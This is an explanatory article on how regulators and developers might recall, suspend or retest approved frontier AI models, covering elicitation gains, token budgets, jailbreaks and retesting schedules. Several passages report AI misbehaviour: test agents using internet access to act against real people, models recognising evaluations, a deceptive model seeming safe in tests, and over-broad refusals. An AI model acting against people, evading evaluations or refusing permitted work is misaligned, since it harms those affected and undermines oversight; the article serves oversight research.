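# Recall, suspension and periodic re-evaluation of approved frontier AI models

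## What does it mean to recall an AI model?

Recalling an AI model means ending the permission to offer it, then trying to remove the copies and stop the uses that already exist. It is the most severe of several measures a government or developer can take when a model that passed its safety review proves more dangerous than the review found. Regulators have long had such powers over medicines and aircraft. AI models don't fit this pattern well because developers' control over them varies. Some exist only on the developer's servers, where the developer can switch them off within minutes, while others are stored on the computers of people the developer doesn't know.

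Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. The earlier *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what the examination will find.

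A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a user's input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of advanced models, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights private and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet to the provider's servers and receive answers. Other developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

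Safeguards are the measures that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. When the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards, often just a cleverly worded prompt. A narrow jailbreak gives a little forbidden help in particular circumstances, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. It said that someone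 probably would eventually, and that it suspected no provider could yet make a model fully resistant.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues list several methods: asking the model to reason step by step, giving it a calculator or a search engine, or training it further on specialised data. The term overlaps with jailbreaking, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* uses "elicit" for what a jailbreak got out of Fable 5. But a jailbreak usually reaches an ability that the developer knew about and had blocked, whereas elicitation can reveal an ability that nobody knew the model had.

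### From an extra filter to a recall

Suppose a company releases a model named Heron after a safety review. A translator uses it through a website. A security firm uses it through the API to look for vulnerabilities in its clients' networks. A hospital group has paid for a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so that patient records never leave the building. Three months later, an outside tester finds a prompt that gets Heron to write working code for attacking water-treatment plants.

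The mildest response is to add safeguards. The company puts a new classifier in front of Heron that blocks requests like the tester's. The translator notices no change, but some of the security firm's legitimate requests are now refused because they look much like an attacker's. Anthropic conceded that many users had complained of overly broad safeguards on Fable 5. The hospital's copy stays unchanged until the hospital installs the new classifier.

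A restriction limits who may use a model, or for what, while the model stays available. The company might limit Heron's security functions to organisations it has vetted, in which case the security firm would have to apply and wait for approval. Anthropic divided access this way at its June launch, when it gave the public Fable 5 with its classifiers and gave a vetted set of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those constraints removed (Quartz, 2026).

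In a rollback, the company replaces the deployed model with an earlier version. Everyone who asks for Heron now gets last year's version. The translator's drafts are a little worse, and the security firm has to repair scripts written for the newer version. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault. The tester's wording may well work on it too, although a weaker model has less information to reveal.

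A suspension stops access temporarily while the authority or the company reconsiders the approval. The translator and the security firm both get an error message. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded what this looks like for a user. On 12 June 2026, Willison was running a script that sent a greeting to Claude Fable 5 about once a minute. The thirty-sixth greeting got a reply, but the thirty-seventh, at 6:59pm Pacific time, got a message that the model was not available, with a recommendation to use an older one.

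Withdrawal ends the company's permission to offer the model. The company must apply again before it can offer Heron, and the translator and the security firm switch to other providers. The hospital still has a working copy, which the withdrawal does not cover because the hospital is not offering Heron to anyone.

Only a recall applies to a hospital's own copy of the model's weights. The company has to tell the hospital's managers what is wrong, get them to delete the weights, and find a way to confirm that they did. It also has to ask about any version the hospital trained further and any software that depends on the model.

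This ranking is rough. A one-week suspension may harm the security firm less than a permanent restriction, and one measure can become another in practice. The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 was written as a restriction, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) points out that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone, which turned the restriction into a suspension. The press called it a recall. The Next Web's headline spoke of an "unprecedented AI model recall", and the law and security journal Just Security published an essay titled *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic also objected to "recalling a commercial model". By the definitions above, however, it was a suspension. According to the law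 firm Steptoe, the department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day with conditions attached.

### Licences, and what "approved" means today

An authority can withdraw approval only if approval was given in the first place. Under a licensing system, which some call pre-approval, a developer must get permission from a public authority before it offers a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues contrast this with ordinary enforcement, in which an authority penalises a company after it breaks a rule. They drew on the examples of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm generally needs permission before it begins, then reports regularly to the government and follows rules that make the activity safer.

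They considered two points at which a government could require a licence. A developer would need a deployment licence before wide release, much as a drug needs testing before anyone may sell it. A development licence would come earlier, before or during training. Their reasons for the earlier licence were that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. As a precedent, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights.

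Anderljung and colleagues held that only the highest-risk AI activities warrant licensing, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger, that regulation could entrench the largest companies, and that an agency short of experts would come to depend on the firms it oversees. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, three of them (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) listed as an open question whether a licensing regime was yet warranted or feasible.

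No international body grants such approvals today. In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for federal oversight, as Just Security's essay notes. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no authority to restrict them, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. They also found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

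For now, therefore, an "approved" model is one that has been subject to some mix of its developer's own review, government testing and the rules of the market it enters. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Taking part in tests, however, is not the same as granting permission. A licence can state in advance which findings will reopen it and what its holder must then show, but the testing of Fable 5 gave Anthropic no comparable terms to rely on when the order came.

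### Life after release in the early proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* remains the fullest early account of what a licence would require once a model is in use. It is a white paper with 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called the suspicion that company authors might tilt such a paper "healthy".)

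The white paper describes two ways a company could lose permission. A supervisory authority could revoke a licence for especially bad conduct, and the paper gives the example of a company that repeatedly releases models that aid cybercrime, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator. A deployment licence would also be "granted and sustained" if the deployer demonstrated compliance with a set of safety standards, so a company that had behaved impeccably could still lose it once its model no longer met them. The second route is the one that matters for Heron, because its makers did nothing wrong.

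The proposed standards sort models into four tiers by assessed risk:

| Result of the assessment | What follows |
|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | No extra limits from frontier regulation |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties; close monitoring, for example for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | Identity checks on customers, limits on further training, bans on some applications |
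| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | No deployment; protection against theft; possible deletion |

A model in the uncertain tier could move to the safest tier if its monitoring period passed without clear evidence of severe risk. A model could also move to a riskier tier. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before each large update. Each repeat would take account of any new techniques for getting more out of a model. If the repeat put the model in a different tier, the developer would promptly change its safeguards to match. Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey of 51 experts, 97% of whom agreed that AI laboratories should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

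Developers would also need the legal and technical ability to roll back a model at short notice. According to the paper, a developer should therefore hold back the weights until publishing them appears sufficiently safe, because a rollback cannot reach a downloaded copy. For the same reason, the paper says nobody should build a service whose sudden loss would be dangerous, unless robust measures guard against that failure. If the hospital in the example relied on Heron to check drug doses overnight, switching it off could hurt patients, and a regulator would hesitate to act.

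These are mostly the developer's duties. The white paper calls for rigour and fairness in moving models between tiers, but it does not specify the procedure for cases where the developer and the authority interpret the same test results differently.

Saparning (2026) took the idea of a sustained licence further in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, treating permission as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval". The proposal scores each use of an AI system, in a given setting and jurisdiction, from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with intended goals (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). In simplified form, the system passes if

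min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ stands for the thresholds that the jurisdiction sets. The weakest score decides, so excellent record-keeping cannot make up for a poor off switch. (The rule makes sense only if a high score for R or E means little risk or little harm to others.) A system that passes gets a digitally signed certificate with its conditions, an expiry date and a status that hospitals or insurers can look up, and the issuer can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or a change in the system's behaviour. Five numbers may be a crude measure of a frontier model. The certificate, though, shows plainly what a continuing approval would consist of.

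The two kinds of approval differ in who has to act when doubts arise. If an authority approves Heron once and for all, the model stays in use until the authority builds a case against it. Under a conditional approval, the company has to keep showing that Heron meets the conditions, and a missed test or an expired certificate can be enough to end the approval. That suits a product whose dangers may emerge late, but it also makes customers less certain that they can keep using the model and gives officials a power they could misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a government power over unsafe models while asking for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein).

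Two questions govern everything that follows. When should an authority reopen an approval? And what can it then undo?

After the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown that it could and would stop a frontier model, but that there was no clear answer as to who should decide or what evidence should trigger the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible. Even a limited release can spread beyond the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

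## How can a model that passed its review become dangerous later?

A safety review records what testers got a model to do with the prompts, tools and computing budget they had at the time. The model's weights stay the same after release unless someone trains it further, but almost everything around them can change. A user may write better instructions, connect the model to a new tool or let it work on a problem for ten times as long, and the model may complete a task it failed in the review. Safeguards that held during the review can also fail later, and sometimes the review itself was faulty.

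### Getting more out of the same weights

The easiest way to improve a model is to write a better prompt. For example, language models solve more arithmetic problems when the prompt includes a few worked solutions with the reasoning written out. Agent software is an ordinary program that improves a model further by running it in a loop, so that the model can split a job into steps, keep notes, run code and try again after a mistake. Anyone with access to a model can write such a program without telling the developer or the authority that approved the model.

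Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure what such techniques add. They surveyed new tools, prompts, agent software, methods for picking the best of several answers, and better data for further training. These techniques improve different tests, with scores in different units, so the researchers converted each improvement into the extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and a technique then raises its performance to p*. Let C′ be the computation the developer would have needed to reach p* by training alone. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

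CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance as much as using five times the training computation would have. One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its makers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

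Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. When a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so for GPT-4 these shares would be about $500,000 and $5,000. A great many organisations could therefore afford the improvement, although few could afford the original training.

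These figures are out of date, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments. The researchers who reported those results may have chosen tests that favored their techniques, and a high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step reasoning on more recent models, the gains were smaller. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their products, so a review in 2026 already includes their effects. It is still relevant that people kept finding cheap improvements after the expensive training was over.

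Some tasks are impossible for a model without tools. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent, built on GPT-4, that controlled laboratory equipment and synthesised several substances. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is meaningless here because no amount of training lets a language model handle liquids by itself. To find out what an attacker could do, a reviewer therefore has to give the model an attacker's tools, which carries its own risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its test agents internet access for this reason during a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people, outside their task. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. Tighter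 controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack.

Further training changes the weights only in the copy being trained. The approved original stays the same, but its review may be a poor guide to the copy. In one case from the 2023 survey, researchers trained a language model further on scientific papers. On the hardest mathematics tests, a small version with this training outscored a version 67 times its size without it. A provider decides who may train a model kept on its own servers, and on what data, but nobody has that control over weights that anyone can download.

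### More computation per answer

Since late 2025, the best-measured source of hidden capability has been the amount of computation a model may use on each attempt at a task. Testers count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually cap it to limit costs. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it would have solved it with a higher cap.

AISI and the security company Irregular tested what models can do with more tokens than the caps allow. They ran models from before and during November 2025 on private hacking exercises, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the additional tokens than older ones. An attempt at the full budget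 cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. Testing is more expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

Later work measured the effect in task length. AISI estimates a model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. With the same increase in tokens, the strongest models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

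This seems to be because long tasks need more tokens. AISI combined 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones that worry safety reviewers. With a budget under 30 million tokens, no model could finish one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The research group Epoch AI has a test that asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. On this test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

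Results outside hacking are more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public tests:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
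| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI did find an improvement of about 25% on these tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Budget size doesn't explain the HealthBench result, since the usual budget there is tiny and extra tokens still added almost nothing.

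AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding, hacking and mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, while someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait weeks to find out whether it worked. If AISI is right, a review's findings about hacking may go out of date faster than its findings about biology.

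These experiments ran the same models with small and large budgets, not at approval and again a year later. They show how much a low-budget first review could miss. The missed capabilities also become easier to reach over time, because token prices keep falling.

### Safeguards, surroundings and faulty tests

A model can become more dangerous in practice even if nobody gets any new ability out of it, most obviously when people find ways past its safeguards. According to a UK government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is progress, but several hours of expert work is still little compared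 with the months or years that a model stays in use. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that government testers had found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment. It patched some, and one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards.

An approved model can also become dangerous because the way it is used changes. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It gave the example of whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. For example, a bank might use an approved model to draft payment instructions, which a clerk then checks. If the bank later lets the model send the payments directly,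 which the reviewers had no reason to consider, a mistake that the clerk would have corrected can lose a customer their savings.

Finally, the first tests may have been faulty. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber capability evaluation in a way that made it impossible for any model to solve. A regulator can learn nothing about a model's abilities from a score of zero on such a test. Tests can also be too easy. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks would have taken a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI could not use the suite to measure the limits of their abilities.

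### From 20% to 45%

Suppose the review of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, included 100 exercises in attacking industrial control systems, run with its safeguards switched off. The authority refuses any model that completes more than 40 unless the developer can show that the safeguards reliably block such attacks. Heron completed 20, so the authority approved it without requiring that evidence. Eight months later, a programmer publishes new agent software for finding bugs. Testers repeat the exercises with Heron running in this software, and it completes 45.

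Heron's weights are identical and the first score was accurate, but it measured Heron's performance with last year's software. With 100 exercises, the new score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from chance alone. The authority can be confident that Heron has improved, but less confident that its true success rate is above 40%.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for this problem, in which protective measures start at a lower capability level than the one regulators consider dangerous. The new software multiplied Heron's score by 2.25. To keep a model under 40% after a gain of that size, the authority would have had to set the limit at approval just below 18%, and Heron would have exceeded it. But nobody knows the multiplier in advance. In an illustrative example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A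 sixfold gain like that would require a limit below 7%, which would also rule out many models that nobody ever manages to improve that much.

A second imaginary model, Egret, completed 60 of the exercises without safeguards, well over the limit, but only 1 with its classifiers switched on. The authority approved it because the developer had shown that the classifiers worked, but someone later found a jailbreak that got past them.

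| | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Heron at approval | 20% | 1% |
| Heron with the new agent software | 45% | 2% |
| Egret at approval | 60% | 1% |
| Egret after the jailbreak | 60% | 50% |

Egret had a safeguard failure. Its abilities are what the authority thought they were, and the remedy is to repair the classifiers and test them again. Any suspension the authority orders can end when the repair works.

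Heron needs a new risk assessment rather than a repair, because the authority has discovered a capability that its review missed. The authority has to assess Heron as though the company had submitted a stronger model. It might decide that Heron's classifiers are good enough, since they still hold the score to 2%. The approval would then depend on those classifiers, as Egret's always did. The hospital group's own copy runs without them, so the relevant figure for that copy would still be 45%.

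To tell the two problems apart, testers need the model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic gave American and British government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. An outside researcher with only the public version can show that something is wrong by getting a dangerous answer from it, but may not know whether the developer had already measured the ability behind that answer. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5 in June 2026, whether the developer had done so determines whether a better filter is enough.

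### Models that recognise a test

Reviews that rely on tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, and that assumption has become weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from the institute's pre-release testing that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One concern is that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

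Recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would anywhere else. Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does by examining a model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. A LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, highlighted that such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The trend has also not been steady. In an earlier comparison, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on being in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

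Apollo Research (2026) described the worst case, in which a model capable of deception recognises its tests, appears harmless in them and acts differently once deployed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the pattern in that worst case. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was true.

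The tests were too pessimistic about these models. But this also means that a test score can depend on the model's guess about what the testers want, and a future model could guess in a way that makes it look safer than it is. Repeating the same test would not expose this, because the model could make the same guess again. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings for this reason. Without that access, an approval based on good behaviour in tests deserves less confidence than one based on a finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability, although a model that could hide its intentions might also hide its abilities.

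### Why an old approval may still hold

The danger may be smaller than the measurements suggest, because gains may level off. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each further technique adds less when people combine several on one task, and AISI notes results from METR suggesting that very large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks. Even in hacking, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so the budget must grow much faster than the scores.

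Hacking is also the area where a performance ceiling is hardest to find. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two simulated attacks, likewise found no plateau. A regulator could reasonably expect a medical question-and-answer score to hold for some time, but not a hacking score.

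A second argument is that newer models soon overtake the old one. An attacker has little reason to spend weeks improving last year's model if this year's can already do the task. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If testers discover a hacking ability in a closed model a year after its approval, a model that anyone can download may already have it, and suspending the old model would achieve little. The argument is weaker if the discovery comes in the first few months, when no substitute exists, or if the old model has worse safeguards than its successors.

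Better elicitation also helps defenders. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a test environment with the same defences as its live systems, every model found something worth fixing. An organisation that repeats the exercise with better agent software or a larger budget will probably find more weaknesses, and can fix them before an attacker finds them. However, a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity in AISI's exercise.

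## How often should an approved model be tested again?

In the Heron example, testers repeated the attack exercises because a programmer had just published better agent software. An authority can't count on someone thinking to do this, so it needs a rule for when to test again. The rule can require new tests at set intervals, when computation or capability has grown by a certain amount, or after particular events.

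### Calendar, growth or events

Under a calendar rule, testers test the model again at a fixed interval, such as every six months. Retesting doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, and an outsider can easily check whether a developer kept to the schedule. However, testers will often repeat tests that find nothing new, and a danger that appears the day after a test goes unexamined until the next one, almost a full interval later.

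A growth rule requires a new test when a measured quantity grows by a set amount. During training, a developer might test a model each time the computation used to train it doubles. After release the weights no longer change, so the rule has to track something else, such as the number of tokens users can use on one attempt. In AISI's hacking exercises, models solved more tasks when they were allowed more tokens, which suggests that this number is worth tracking. But a developer can't see how much computation a hospital uses when it runs the model on its own servers, and better agent software can improve a model without using any more computation.

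Under an event rule, testers retest the model when something happens that could change the result, such as a new elicitation method, a serious incident, a connection to new tools or a release to more people. This can give the quickest response, but somebody has to notice the event and judge it important. That is usually the developer, who pays for the test and may lose sales because of it.

### What the current rules require

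The European Union has the most detailed rules in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and one way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to submit a Model Report before release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

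The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. This could happen because one of the listed conditions has come true, the model has gained tools or more computation per answer, or people have started using it differently. It could also happen because of a serious incident or near miss, or because advances in testing make the original assessment look inaccurate. The new software for Heron would count as such an advance. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the update before it offers the changed version. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

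A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full risk assessment, at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the code's criteria.

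The exemption for unchanged models leaves a gap. Heron's weights stayed the same, so its maker could believe in good faith that the exemption applied, and only a new test would show that it didn't. The European Commission's text partly closes the gap by requiring lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. The developer sets trigger points for these tests based on time, training computation, computation per answer, user access or similar measures. With some exceptions, it must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could find a problem like Heron's without waiting for the developer to look for it.

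These duties applied to new models first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they covered every model released from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the safety of its models "at the time of publication", so the reports cover models already in use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the interval between reports as three to six months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

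METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine of them, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, address when or how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's main commitment applies at release. The company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Old models can cross these levels too, but the company will only find out if it tests them again.

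It is hard to hold a company to commitments of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The EU code has some of the same weakness because the developer decides whether a change is "material".

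In June 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives circulated a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), that would give that judgement to outside auditors. It would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines these developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. The audits would begin within a year of the law's passage and then take place twice a year. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that this went well beyond the independent audits in a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed.

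The audits would cover the company's whole system for managing risk, including its monitoring of released models. The draft does not specifically require the auditor to rerun dangerous-capability tests on each model, so a company could pass two audits a year while a model like Heron went untested. The draft reduces this risk by requiring an auditor to tell CAISI's director within seven days if it concludes that new information or newly emerged capabilities have made an earlier favourable finding invalid. The director could also order an extra audit, for example after a serious incident. The developer would have to publish reports on individual models only when it released a new one.

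A successor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an outside assessment at least every six months, which would cover models they use only internally. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

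Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios in June that each company's most capable models should be assessed regularly, "say, quarterly". She worried that tests required before a release may be rushed because companies are in a hurry to launch. A quarterly assessment would not hold up a launch, and it would include unreleased models that thieves could steal or employees could misuse.

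### How long a danger goes unaddressed

The effect of a schedule can be estimated with a little arithmetic. Suppose testers examine a model every T months, and a new danger appears at a random moment between two tests. The next test is then half an interval away on average, or T/2. Each test finds the danger with probability d. If d is 0.8, one test in five misses it, and one time in 25 the following test misses it as well. Adding up all such possibilities gives an average of (1 − d)/d missed tests, here 0.25, and each miss costs another T months. Finally, the authority needs L months to decide what to do. The expected delay between the danger and the action is

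T/2 + T(1 − d)/d + L

With d = 0.8 and L = 0.5, six-monthly tests give 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 months. Quarterly tests give 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.75 months. The table adds other intervals and a less reliable test, with L still at half a month:

| Interval between tests | Delay if d = 0.8 | Delay if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 18.5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.75 months | 5 months |
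| 1 month | 1.25 months | 2 months |

Quarterly tests that each have a 50% chance of detecting a danger find it no sooner, on average, than six-monthly tests that each have an 80% chance. An authority with a fixed budget may therefore do better to improve its tests than to repeat weak ones more often.

The formula assumes that every test is a fresh chance to find the danger. If Heron's testers keep using last year's agent software, they will miss its new ability however often they test. The formula also leaves out users and independent researchers, who may discover the danger between tests and shorten the delay. Half a month for the decision is probably optimistic. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would have seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer held, and the developer would have another 21 to send the government its response, for a total of four weeks. However, an auditor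 who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Whether five months is too long depends on how long the model stays ahead of its rivals. On cyber tasks, the leading open-weight models in AISI's comparison were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a danger emerges soon after a closed model's release, a five-month delay could use up that lead. A delay of 2.75 months would leave roughly one to four months in which a suspension could still keep the ability away from most people. The delays are shorter relative to the time a model is on sale. If Heron's maker sold it for 18 months, five months would be 28% of that time and 2.75 months 15%.

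Adding an event rule can shorten the delay considerably. Suppose the authority keeps its six-monthly tests but also runs a test within half a month of any new elicitation method. The extra test finds the danger four times in five. Otherwise the danger remains until a scheduled test finds it, which takes another 4.5 months on average. The expected delay is 0.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.5 = 1.9 months, which is shorter than with quarterly testing. But the rule helps only when someone notices the new method. For dangers with no visible trigger, the delay is still five months. The authority would have to spot the trigger for nearly three-quarters of new dangers for this arrangement to beat quarterly testing alone. An authority that knows little about what users are doing should therefore prefer a short interval.

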